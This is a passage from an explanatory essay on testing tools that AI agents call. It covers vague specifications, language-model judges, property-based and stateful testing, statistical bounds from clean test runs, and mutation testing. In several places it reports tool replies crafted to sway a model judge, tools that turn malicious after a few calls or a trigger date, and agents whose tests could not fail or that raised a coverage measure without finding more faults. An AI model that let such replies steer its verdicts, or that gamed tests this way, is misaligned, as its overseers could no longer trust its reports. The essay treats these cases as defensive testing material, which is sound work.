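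A tester can check a tool's answer against the tool's own description, but the description may be too vague to reveal an error. Developers are more likely to write ordinary documentation than a formal specification, and Barr and colleagues point out that such text is often partial and ambiguous. "Converts an amount from one currency to another" leaves out which day's rate the tool uses and whether it takes a fee. A tool that returns 91.54 euros instead of 92 fits that description, so a tester who relies on the description alone can't call the missing half per cent a fault. One remedy in the survey is to work systematically through the possible sequences of inputs and write down what the program should do for each. This tends to uncover many missing and inconsistent requirements, but the number of sequences can grow exponentially.

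A more detailed description wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that the tool's author wrote it. Alan Turing suggested that developers write down statements about how their programs should behave and that testers check them. This is a good way to find an honest developer's mistakes, but a dishonest developer can keep the description of any misconduct vague, or document a data leak as "sharing usage data with partners". To detect that kind of misconduct, a tester needs a standard from someone else, such as the user whose data it is.

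### Language models as judges

A language model can read a vague description and apply general knowledge to it, much as a human tester would. Rough recent exchange rates would be enough for a model to reject 29 euros for 100 dollars without looking anything up, but it would have no reason to reject 91.54 unless someone gave it the day's rate. MCPShield, the defence from the first section, uses a model to judge tools.

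Software companies also use language models to write tests. Harman and colleagues describe one such system at Meta, called ACH. It guarantees that each test passes consistently on the current code and catches a fault that no existing test would catch. Engineers can be confident in these tests because the right answers come from the program's current behaviour, not from the model.

But such tests can't find faults that the program already has. Harman and colleagues call this the Regression Only Trap. If an agent's model wrote tests for the faulty converter this way, it would record 29 euros as the expected answer, and the converter would pass every time.

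A model has to write tests that fail when the current code is wrong, so it needs its own view of what the code should do. A failed test may mean that the program is faulty or that the model's expectation is mistaken, and someone has to find out which. Harman and colleagues regard generating such tests just before a code change goes live as the most challenging and impactful problem in software testing. They also think progress in language models has made this a good time to try. Their 2025 paper sets out definitions and deployment options for this work, but it doesn't establish how often a model's verdicts are wrong.

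Any measurement of how well a model spots wrong replies should report misses and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a model misses 10 per cent of wrong replies and rejects 5 per cent of right ones, and a tool gets 1 reply in 100 wrong. Out of 10,000 replies, the model would catch 90 of the 100 wrong ones but also reject 495 right ones. It would be right about 95 per cent of the time overall, yet only about 15 per cent of its rejections would be correct. An agent that dropped a tool at the first rejection would discard many good tools.

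Those rates would also have to hold when a tool's author is trying to pass the test. A model reads the reply it is judging, so the reply can influence its judgment. The first section described an agent that reviewed a paper too generously because the paper praised itself. A converter could likewise return 29 euros with a note attributing the figure to an emergency devaluation announced that morning. A model might believe the note, but checking the figure arithmetically against a published rate would still expose the error.

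## What does property-based testing add?

To check a relation like the round trip, a tester still needs amounts and currencies to try. A person choosing them will probably pick dollars, euros and round numbers. In property-based testing, a program generates the inputs, often hundreds of them, and checks the same statement on every one.

Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, introduced the method with a library of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. They describe it as a combination of two fairly old ideas, random testing and the use of a specification as an oracle. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, put the goal in a formula. Let *X* be the set of possible inputs, *pre* the condition that makes an input valid, and *P* the property. The tester would like to know whether

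∀*x* ∈ *X*: *pre*(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

The property should hold for every valid input. There are usually far too many to try them all, so the tester writes a generator, code that draws valid inputs at random, and checks the property on those.

### A failing case on the converter

Suppose the converter has a version of the yen fault from the first section. Its results in yen are a hundred times too large, but it converts from yen correctly. The tester's property is that converting an amount into another currency and back returns the original amount, to within 1 per cent to allow for rounding. The generator picks a whole amount between 1,000 and 100,000 and two different currencies from six: dollars, euros, pounds, Swiss francs, Canadian dollars and yen.

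QuickCheck runs 100 tests by default. A third of the currency pairs include the yen, so this property will almost certainly fail within the first dozen or so tests. Say the first failure is 48,317 Swiss francs, which the tool converts into yen and back into 4,831,700 francs. The tester can't yet tell whether the amount, the francs or the yen caused the failure. QuickCheck then shrinks the failing input by trying simpler ones and keeping those that still fail.

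| Input tried | Amount that comes back | What the library does |
|---|---|---|
| 48,317 francs, by way of yen | 4,831,700 francs | Looks for something simpler |
| 1,000 francs, by way of yen | 100,000 francs | Keeps the smaller amount |
| 1,000 dollars, by way of yen | 100,000 dollars | Keeps the dollars |
| 1,000 dollars, by way of euros | 1,000 dollars | Puts the yen back |

The search ends with the case of 1,000 dollars by way of yen, which shows the tester where to look. Claessen and Hughes credit shrinking to Andy Gill, a user who added it to QuickCheck because some failing inputs were too large to understand. Newer libraries, such as Hypothesis for Python, shrink failing inputs automatically.

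If the tool had also misread yen by the same factor, the two mistakes would have cancelled out. The property is too weak to catch such a pair of mistakes, so it would have passed however many inputs the test generated.

### Generators that miss the fault

Suppose the tester adds the Indonesian rupiah to the list, at 16,000 to the dollar. A correct converter changes 1,000 rupiah into 0.0625 dollars, which it rounds to the nearest cent, 0.06 dollars. Converting that back gives 960 rupiah, so the property fails by 4 per cent even though the tool works as it should.

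Drawing only large amounts, say ten million units and up, would fix this, but it would also let through the converter from the previous section that takes one unit of currency off every result. With the old range, 1,000 yen converted to dollars and back would have come out as about 850 yen. With the new one, the missing units would be far less than 1 per cent of any result.

Claessen and Hughes encountered both problems. The errors they found were divided about evenly between the generator, the stated property and the program itself, so a failed test doesn't prove that the program is faulty. They also warn of a "false sense of security" when a program passes many trivial tests. In one example, they tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. Short lists are much more likely to be sorted by chance, so only 19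 of the 100 tests used a list with more than one element. They fixed this with a generator that produces sorted lists directly.

AI agents make similar mistakes when they write the tests. For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing ones that generic random inputs would rarely trigger. Agents told to write property-based tests found between 42 and 83 per cent of them, depending on the model. In a sample of the misses, 31 per cent happened because the agent had set its test to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31 per cent because the range of generated inputs didn't include them.

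### Testing a sequence of calls

Stateful property-based testing generates sequences of calls to trigger faults that depend on earlier calls. The tester writes a simple model of what the tool should remember, runs each sequence on both the model and the tool, and compares the results. Well-Typed's *qsm in depth* (2019) does this for a file system, using a simple imitation file system as the model.

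Suppose a shopping-basket tool can add an item, remove one and list the contents, and the model is an ordinary list. The library generates thirty calls, after which the model contains one packet of tea but the tool's basket is empty. Shrinking might reduce these to four calls: add tea, add tea, remove tea, list. The tool has removed both packets instead of one, a bug that a tester who tried each action once would have missed.

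Real faults can take longer sequences than this to trigger. *Qcheck in industry* (2013) describes a bug in a media proxy, a component of a telephone system, that testers found by generating requests to add callers to a call and remove them. The sequence that exposed it was add, add, remove, add, remove, add, remove. There were never more than two callers at once, so no single step looks unusual.

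Comparing a tool's behavior with a model also helps when the tool reports success without doing the work. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a catalogue of ordinary bugs, includes five issues in which software logged an operation as successful but the intended effect didn't occur. A test sequence that writes something and then reads it back can expose this kind of failure, which checking only the success message would miss.

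The length of the sequences limits which faults the tests can find. Hypothesis normally tries up to 100 sequences of up to 50 steps. A tester can instead ask for up to 50 sequences of up to 100 steps, which Hypothesis' *Stateful tests* presents as a straight trade. Either way, the tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. With three actions to choose from at each step, there are about 7 × 10²³ sequences of 50 steps. But the tests can still find a fault like the one with the tea, because it needs only a few steps in the right order, and one long sequence contains many short ones.

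Property-based testing could easily have caught Deadbugz, the text-formatting server whose descriptions turned malicious after three calls. The tester would need two actions, calling a tool and requesting the descriptions again, and a model in which the descriptions never change. Almost any sequence of 50 steps would trigger the change, and shrinking would reduce that sequence to three calls and a request. But Sharp7Extend's silent failures started at least half an hour after launch, long after 50 quick calls would have finished.

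The first section's converter, which switches to last year's rates after a hundred calls in a day, is harder to test. If the tester can reset the tool's count before each sequence, a 50-step sequence will never reach the switch. If the tool is remote and the tester can't reset it, the count carries over and the switch comes during the third sequence. Every conversion then fails, so shrinking reduces the case to a single call, which doesn't show that the hundred calls before it caused the failure and which works again the next morning.

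Bugs that span several calls seem to be hard for agents too. Jing and colleagues report that agents found an average of 66 per cent of the bugs with the simplest triggers and 51 per cent of those that involved several calls or functions, across the eight models in their main experiment.

### Generating calls from a tool's input schema

A library needs a description of a valid call before it can generate calls, and an MCP server publishes one for each tool in the input schema. Testers of ordinary web services have long worked from similar descriptions, because many services describe their requests in a machine-readable format called OpenAPI. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these testing systems. QuickREST turns an OpenAPI description into generators and properties, and Schemathesis derives tests from the same kind of description. RESTler also works out which requests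 produce something that other requests need. For the shopping basket, it would create a basket first and then use the returned identifier to add an item. A later system, MOREST, updates its model of these dependencies based on the service's responses.

A loose schema makes it hard to generate useful tests. If the converter's schema lists the thirty currencies it accepts, every generated call can be valid. If the schema defines a currency only as a string of three capital letters, there are 17,576 possible strings, and only about 3 in a million random pairs would name two different currencies that the tool accepts. Nearly all the tests would then check how the tool rejects invalid currencies.

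Schemas are also much more useful for generating inputs than for checking outputs. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 1,856 MCP tools. All of them have an input schema, but only 234, about one in eight, have an output schema, and most of the descriptions are brief. A tester can therefore generate calls to almost any MCP tool automatically, but will usually have to look elsewhere for properties to check.

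Black-box tests can miss many violations of even a detailed specification. Sun and colleagues compared the MCP specification with the code of two official libraries that developers use to build clients and servers, and confirmed 32 places where a library failed to enforce a rule. One library, for example, accepted 1,001 for a setting that must lie between 0 and 1. Two existing black-box test suites exposed none of the 32. One reason, according to Sun and colleagues, is that the tester's own software may not let the tester build the invalid message that would reveal the gap.

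### Agents that write the tests

Somebody still has to think of the properties. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave this job to an AI agent. The agent read a piece of Python code, its documentation and any code that called it. It then proposed properties, and wrote and ran Hypothesis tests for them. When a test failed, the agent used a checklist to decide whether the code or the test was at fault, and reported the failures it judged to be real bugs.

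The agent had instructions to test only properties that the code explicitly claimed. One library had a function that splits a table of names and values into chunks. The agent tested whether the chunks could be put back together into the original table, and they couldn't. In the shrunken case, a table with two entries, the function returned the first entry twice and lost the second.

The agent examined 933 modules from 100 packages and wrote 984 reports, at about $5.56 each. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of these and judged 56 per cent to be valid bugs and 32 per cent to be both valid and worth reporting to the developers. With so small a sample, the true share of valid bugs could easily be anywhere from 42 to 70 per cent. The 56 per cent may also overstate the agent's accuracy, because the researchers drew the 50 from the four-fifths of reports that a language model had scored highest.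 The two reviewers often disagreed before settling on a verdict, so deciding what counts as a bug was hard even for people who could read the code.

Maaz and colleagues carefully selected five especially interesting bugs to report to the developers, but one was not a bug. The agent had found that a function returned Easter dates that were not Sundays. The developers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar.

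Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent in 2026, with a newer model, on ten programs that included databases, compilers and system software. They reported 180 bugs. Developers confirmed 109, 65 of them new, rejected 3, and had not yet responded to the rest. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or similar failures. The others were wrong results. For example, one database's function for replacing text returned nothing, instead of an empty text, when given an empty text. The agent found this by comparing the function with Python's own version on random text.

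The low rejection rate is due in large part to filtering. A language model discarded failures that looked like false alarms, and the researchers reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. When they manually checked 30 unfiltered failures from another run of the agent, only 9 were real bugs.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the properties themselves. In Jing and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 found 39 per cent of the planted bugs when told to write a test that fails, and 81 per cent when told to use property-based testing and cover the whole documentation. But under the first instructions it tended to stop after one bug, so the gain may have come largely from being told to keep going. Two weaker models did slightly worse with the property-based instructions.

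Agents can also improve a generator by trial and error. In *Ephyra*, Keles (2026) used agents to write generators and tune them against measures such as how much of a program's code the tests ran. This found 349 bugs in 14 systems, but Keles found that an agent may raise the measure without making the tests better at finding faults. A black-box tester couldn't measure how much code the tests ran anyway, because that requires access to the running code.

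The agents in these studies could read the source code, a large advantage over someone testing a stranger's remote server. The advantage may matter less than it seems, because Naziri and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the properties their agent tested were stated in the documentation and only 14 per cent in the code. They also tried an older system that uses only the documentation. It produced about twice as many failures, but a smaller share of them were real (4 in a sample of 30), so the two systems may have found similar numbers of real faults. The samples are too small to say more. However, the programs in that study have proper manuals, which most MCP tools lack.

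Documentation doesn't help much if the program never shows the behaviour in question. Naziri and colleagues give the example of cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. Its manual explains which lines of a configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but nothing in the program's output shows how it read a given line. The program allows at most 1,000 settings, so the agent wrote a file with exactly 1,000 and added the line it wanted to test. An error would mean the program had counted that line as a setting. This method depended on the agent knowing about the limit.

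These studies also looked for honest mistakes. Under Maaz and colleagues' checklist, the agent should treat a failure as a false alarm if the input is an extreme case that breaks an unstated assumption, or if the code never claimed the property. This avoids wasting an honest developer's time, but it would let a dishonest author decide what counts as misbehaviour.

### What a pass means

When a property passes 100 tests, the library has found no counterexample among those 100 inputs. The confidence this deserves depends partly on statistics, but also on the property. The doubling test, for example, would still miss the 0.29 exchange rate after a million inputs.

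A property can also cover side effects. For postmark-mcp, a tester could have required each outgoing request to list only the recipients the agent specified, and the bad version would have failed on the first email. But the tester would have had to think of this property and be able to see the requests.

Sometimes a test passes because it can't fail. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz and colleagues describe a run in which the agent reread a passing test and saw that it had wrapped the whole test in code that catches errors, so a failure would have gone unnoticed. The agent removed the wrapping, reran the test, and found a bug.

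## How much does a run of clean tests prove?

Suppose a tester draws 300 conversions at random from the kind an agent will request, checks every answer against published rates, and finds no errors. The converter may still make mistakes. If it got one answer in a thousand wrong, it would pass this test about three times in four. A clean run of 300 can rule out common faults but not one that rare, and a short calculation shows how common a fault must be for the run to rule it out.

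### The bound from a clean run

Suppose a tool fails on each call with probability *p*, independently of its other calls. The chance of *n* clean calls in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tool that fails on 5 per cent of calls would pass every test in about one in five million runs of 300 tests, so a tester who sees 300 clean calls can dismiss a failure rate that high. A tool that fails on 1 per cent of calls would pass every test in about one run in twenty.

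By convention, testers dismiss any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 tests this comes to 0.99 per cent. Statisticians call it a 95 per cent upper confidence bound.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a particular disaster can't rule out that it happens in 5 per cent of such operations.

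| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 later calls at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 300 | 0.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 9.5% |

Three clean calls, about as many as a casual trial includes, can't rule out a tool that fails more often than it works. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests.

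The last column gives the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 calls, 1 − (1 − *p*)^1000, with *p* set to the bound. An agent may well call a tool more often than the tester did, so a failure rate that sounds low can do a lot of damage. After 300 clean tests, the tester can't rule out a tool that is almost certain to fail at least once in the agent's next 1,000 calls. Reducing that worst-case chance to 5 per cent would take about 58,000 clean tests.

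The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 300 clean tests, a perfect converter gets the same bound of 0.99 per cent as one that fails once in a thousand calls. The "95 per cent" means that a tester who applies the method to many tools will set the bound below a tool's true failure rate at most 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this particular converter fails on fewer than 1 call in 100.

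### The same calculation for 140 skills

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used this calculation to check an automated scan of skills from two online marketplaces. The scan had judged 5,971 skills benign. Reviewers drew 140 of these at random, read every file in them, and found no threats. With *n* = 140 the formula gives 2.1 per cent, so the scan could have missed as many as 126 of the 5,971 without making the reviewers' result surprising. That is more than a third of the number it flagged as malicious or suspicious, which was 338.

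The chance in this calculation comes from which skills the reviewers drew, since each skill's files either contained a missed threat when the reviewer opened them or didn't. The result is therefore an upper bound on the share of skills with missed threats at one time. Someone who picks one of the 5,971 at random can use 2.1 per cent as an upper bound on the chance that the scan missed a threat in it. But the calculation doesn't cover what that skill will do next month. AIR's test skill, whose authors rewrote a linked web page after people had installed the skill, could have been one of the 140 clean readings.

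The bound doesn't apply directly to other skills either, because Pandey and colleagues left out the most and least popular skills, and one publisher supplied 266 of the 6,309 they scanned.

### Starting from a prior belief

A tester who wants to know how likely the tool is to fail, rather than which failure rates the trial has ruled out, must start with an assumption about how likely failure is. In the Bayesian approach, this assumption is a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate seems before the trial. Each clean call shifts weight towards the lower rates. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas of this kind for software that combine random test results with the tester's prior assumptions and information about the inputs the program will receive.

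The simplest prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *n* clean calls, the distribution of *p* has the density

(*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*

Its average is 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance that the next *m* calls are all clean is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

For the converter with 300 clean tests, the average failure rate is 0.33 per cent, and the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 calls is 77 per cent. This is lower than the figure in the table because it averages over all possible rates instead of using the highest rate the tests haven't ruled out. The chance of getting through another 300 calls without a failure is almost exactly half. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same result for running time. If the tester has no other information, a program that has run for a thousand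 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand without failing.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, work through the real case of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. With the prior above, 4,602 simulated demands without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that it meets this requirement, but there is still an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 demands. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating the bound as the actual failure rate, especially since the remaining 1 per cent covers all higher failure rates, up to that of a system that always fails.

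Littlewood and Wright also ask what should happen if the software fails during the test and the developers repair it. If the developers can keep repeating the same test, even a system that fails once in 1,000 demands will eventually pass, because it has about a 1 per cent chance each time. Littlewood and Wright therefore count the earlier failure as evidence. If it came on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software needs 5,635 clean demands instead of 4,602. The same problem with retesting arises when someone reruns a trial on a flaky agent tool until it passes and reports only the last run.

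The choice of prior can matter a great deal. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when nothing has gone wrong yet. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts the converter's average failure rate after 300 clean tests at 0.17 per cent, half the earlier figure.

The disagreement is bigger if the tester thinks the tool might have no faults. Suppose the tester starts by giving the converter an even chance of being fault-free. If every failure rate is equally likely for a faulty converter, 300 clean calls raise that chance to 99.7 per cent. If a faulty converter would fail only once in 10,000 calls, they raise it to just 50.7 per cent. The test results are the same in both cases, so nearly all the increase in the first case comes from the assumption that a faulty converter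 would fail early.

One response is to assume less before testing. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only those prior beliefs that earlier evidence can justify, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) applies this method to confidence that software will never fail. After a clean run, the worst case is that faulty software fails as rarely as the stated beliefs allow. This seems the right case to plan for with an untrusted tool, since somebody who hides a fault on purpose will try to make it rare during testing.

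### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Thirty thousand probes at one a second take a little over eight hours. That is practical for a free currency converter, expensive for a tool that charges per call, and out of the question for one that makes real payments.

Software that people's lives depend on needs far more testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running one copy of a system that just met this requirement would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. The safety standard IEC 61508 nevertheless recommends statistical testing, though *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges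 how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

Few agent tools need to be that reliable, and Butler and Finelli estimate shorter testing times for software that receives inputs rarely and can process them quickly. If a system gets one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, their estimate falls to 16 days. So a tester could support a modest reliability claim about a converter that an agent calls a few times a day.

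Comparing two tools may catch fewer errors than their separate failure rates suggest, because they may fail on the same calls. Suppose a tester has shown that each of two converters fails on at most 1 per cent of calls. If they fail independently, both will fail on the same call at most once in 10,000, and the agent could catch nearly every error by comparing their outputs. In an experiment reported by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that is hard for one team to handle correctly tends to be hard for the others too. The tester would therefore have to measure how often the two converters fail together, which requires the long test that the comparison was meant to avoid.

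A developer's good record is another source of confidence. Littlewood and Strigini treat past products as trials and calculate that after *n* successes out of *n*, the chance of another is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After the fifteen good versions of postmark-mcp, the formula would have given the next one a 16 in 17 chance of being good, about 94 per cent, but that version stole emails. The formula assumes that every version has the same chance of being bad, whereas here the developer decided which version would be bad.

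Prior beliefs can't make up for a large shortfall in testing either, unless they are already strong enough to make the test almost unnecessary. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing essentially has to believe it at the start. They mention that British nuclear guidelines dealt with this by forbidding safety assessments to assume that critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands.

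### What the numbers assume

These calculations all assume that the tests are independent, that the tester can recognise a failure, that the tool stays the same, and that the tests resemble real use. Each assumption can easily fail for an agent's tools.

If the tester converts 100 dollars into euros 300 times, and the tool computes the same answer from the same rate each time, the tester has done only one test, so *n* = 1 and the bound is 95 per cent. The problem is milder when the tester makes the 300 calls in 30 sessions of ten, and a fault affects either every call in a session or none. The trial then counts as 30 tests, and the bound rises from about 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

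The result depends just as much on the tester's oracle, the check that decides whether each test passed. Clean tests only bound the rate of failures the check can catch. If it catches half of all failures, the bound on the true failure rate doubles, from 1 per cent to 2, and if it catches a tenth, the bound is ten times as high. A check on postmark-mcp's replies would have caught none of its blind copies, so even a million clean replies would have set no bound on the rate of theft. The reactor test avoided this problem because everyone involved accepted that they could judge correctly whether the software had handled each demand.

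If somebody changes the tool, the count of clean tests has to start again, because the earlier tests were of different software. For the same reason, the reactor's regulator counted only clean demands since the last repair. The regulator knew when repairs happened, but the user of a remote tool may not know when it has changed.

The remaining condition is that the tests follow the operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions that a program meets in real use. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, makes this part of the definition of statistical testing, in which a random process should produce each test case with the probability it would have in actual use. For the reactor, the engineers first listed types of emergency, such as a broken pipe, and then drew details like the size and position of the break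 at random. A property-based testing library that picks currencies evenly from a list is good at finding faults, but its 300 clean tests bound the failure rate only for a user who also picks currencies evenly.

A tester who knows how the profile differs can use Miller and colleagues' formulas to adjust for it. Suppose only 30 of the 300 test conversions involved yen, but the agent's user in Tokyo will need yen almost every time. The estimate should then rest mainly on those 30 tests. Under the prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the average failure rate for yen is 1/32, or about 3 per cent, instead of 0.33 per cent. If none of the tests involved yen, the estimate is 50 per cent, which is the average of the prior.

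### Why clean calls today don't bound next year

The date of a call is also part of the operational profile. Suppose a tool may have a trigger date. Let *q* be its failure rate before that date and *r* its failure rate afterwards. If the tester makes *n* calls before the date, the chance that they are all clean is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

Since *r* doesn't appear in this expression, the calls can't rule out any value of it. Ten thousand clean calls today put *q* below about 0.03 per cent, and a million would put it below 0.0003 per cent, but *r* could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

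The sabotaged NuGet database libraries are an example of this, with *q* at zero and *r* at about 20 per cent. A tester who ran 10,000 clean queries in December 2026 would get a correct bound on that month's failure rate. But from 8 August 2027, one version of the sabotage would raise the failure rate to more than 600 times that bound.

A Bayesian calculation doesn't avoid this problem. If the tester's beliefs about *r* don't depend on *q*, the trial doesn't change them. Clean calls do raise confidence in how the tool will behave next year if the tester already believes that a tool which works well now will probably keep working well. But that belief has to come from somewhere else, such as knowing who wrote the tool, because the calls provide no evidence for it.

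Butler and Finelli point out in a footnote that if the chance of failure changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time that matters, with the system in the state it would be in by then. For a local tool, testers can do some of this by setting the sandbox's clock to a new random date in 2027 for each test. The NuGet version with the August trigger would be active on 146 of the year's 365 days, so about 8 per cent of single-query tests would crash, and 60 tests would have a better than 99 per cent chance of exposing it. A clean run of such tests would put a bound on the chance of failure in 2027, but not in any later year.

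## How can a tester tell whether the probes are any good?

The bounds in the previous section depend on how many failures the tester's checks would detect. Three hundred clean probes don't show this, because the converter may work well or the probes may be too weak to expose its faults. To check the probes, a tester can run them on a converter with a known fault and see whether any of them expose it.

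*Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) helped turn this idea into a method now known as mutation testing. The tester makes many copies of a program, plants one small fault in each to create a "mutant", and runs the same tests on all of them. A test kills a mutant if its result shows that the mutant behaves differently from the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

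### Five mutants of the converter

Suppose the tester has the converter's code. The code contains a table in which a dollar is worth 0.92 euros, 0.75 pounds or 155 yen. It rejects negative amounts. If the two currencies are the same, it uses a rate of 1. Otherwise, it looks up the rate. It then multiplies the amount by the rate and rounds the result to the nearest hundredth, or to the nearest whole unit for yen.

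The tester starts with three probes, which convert 100 dollars into euros, pounds and yen, and later adds two more.

| Planted change | 100 dollars into euros, pounds and yen | 5 cents into yen | Zero dollars into euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by the rate instead of multiplying | Killed | Killed | Survives |
| Rounds down instead of to the nearest unit | Survives | Killed | Survives |
| Rounds yen to hundredths, like other currencies | Survives | Killed | Survives |
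| Refuses zero as well as negative amounts | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| Looks up the rate even between a currency and itself | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The three original probes kill only one mutant. One of them converts 100 dollars into yen, but the result is exactly 15,500 yen, so there is nothing to round. A probe that converts five cents kills two more mutants, since the result is 7.75 yen, which the converter should round to 8. The probe with an amount of zero kills the fourth.

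No probe can kill the last one. The table already gives a rate of 1 between each currency and itself, so looking it up changes nothing. This is an equivalent mutant, a copy whose code differs but whose behaviour doesn't. Testers leave such mutants out of the count:

score = killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The three original probes therefore score 1 out of 4, or 25 per cent. Adding the five-cent probe raises the score to 75 per cent, and then adding the zero probe raises it to 100 per cent.

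In general, no program can identify every equivalent mutant, so someone has to examine the survivors or accept a score that is too low. The score also depends on which mutants are counted, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports a score for one property of 26 per cent when counting every mutant, but 41 per cent when counting only mutants in code that the tests ran.

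The score measures the quality of the checks as well as the inputs. Hossain and Dwyer (2022), in *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics*, list four conditions for detecting a fault. The test must run the faulty code, the fault must corrupt the program's internal state, the error must reach the output, and the check must judge that output wrong. Code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, measures only the first condition. For example, a tester who checks the converter only with the doubling property can't kill the mutant that divides by the rate, because that property holds for any fixed rate.

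Killing a mutant also doesn't show that the original is right. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, describes a program that converts line endings in text files. One mutant unexpectedly survived a test because the original program had a fault that made both fail in the same way. One author had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct.

### Why small faults might be enough

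A programmer can make much bigger mistakes than changing one symbol. Mutation testing relies on two assumptions to deal with this.

The competent programmer hypothesis is that a programmer who understands the task will write a program that is correct or close to correct. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980), Budd, DeMillo and colleagues call a program that breaks this assumption "pathological".

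The coupling effect means that tests that catch all the small faults will also catch larger ones. According to the textbook, a complex mistake amounts to several small changes, so a test that detects one of them may well detect the whole mistake. This fails if the changes hide each other's effects, like the two yen mistakes in the fourth section that cancel out in a round trip.

Budd and colleagues tested the method with a "beat the system" experiment. They gave a skilled tester 11 programs containing 25 errors and told the tester what the errors were. The tester then tried to find inputs that would kill all the mutants without exposing the errors. This was impossible for 20 of the 25 errors, so any tests that killed all the mutants would have exposed them. Testing every branch in the code, a common alternative, would have guaranteed catching only 8.

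Three of the five errors that could escape involved missing code, such as a condition the programmer forgot. Mutants come from changing existing code, so they are less likely to draw attention to missing code.

### How closely mutants resemble real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs, and generated about 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared test sets with and without a test that exposed it. For 73 per cent of the faults, adding such a test also killed at least one more mutant, so a developer who had written tests to kill those mutants might have found the fault too.

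The other 95 faults had no such link to a mutant. Just and colleagues thought that better ways of generating mutants could cover 32 of them, but saw no obvious way to cover the remaining 63. Most of those 63 were wrong algorithms. Seven came from extra code that the developers had to delete, and three from specific wrong values, such as a table entry that only one key reaches. A converter with one wrong rate among its 870 possible conversions would have this last kind of fault.

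Just and colleagues also found that test suites with higher mutation scores tended to detect more real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, pointed out that larger suites tend to do better on both measures because they contain more tests. They examined 299 real faults in C and Java programs and found correlations mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but only between about 0.05 and 0.20 when the suites were the same size.

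The correlations are weak partly because few mutants behave like any particular real fault. Most of the faults had at least one mutant that imitated them well, but only about 1 per cent of all mutants behaved even moderately like the fault under study. The other mutants affect the score without showing whether the tests would catch that fault.

A very high mutation score still helped. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring tenth of test suites with randomly chosen suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were on average 11 percentage points more likely to detect faults in the Java programs and 46 points more likely in the C programs. But for 40 per cent of the Java faults, there was no significant improvement.

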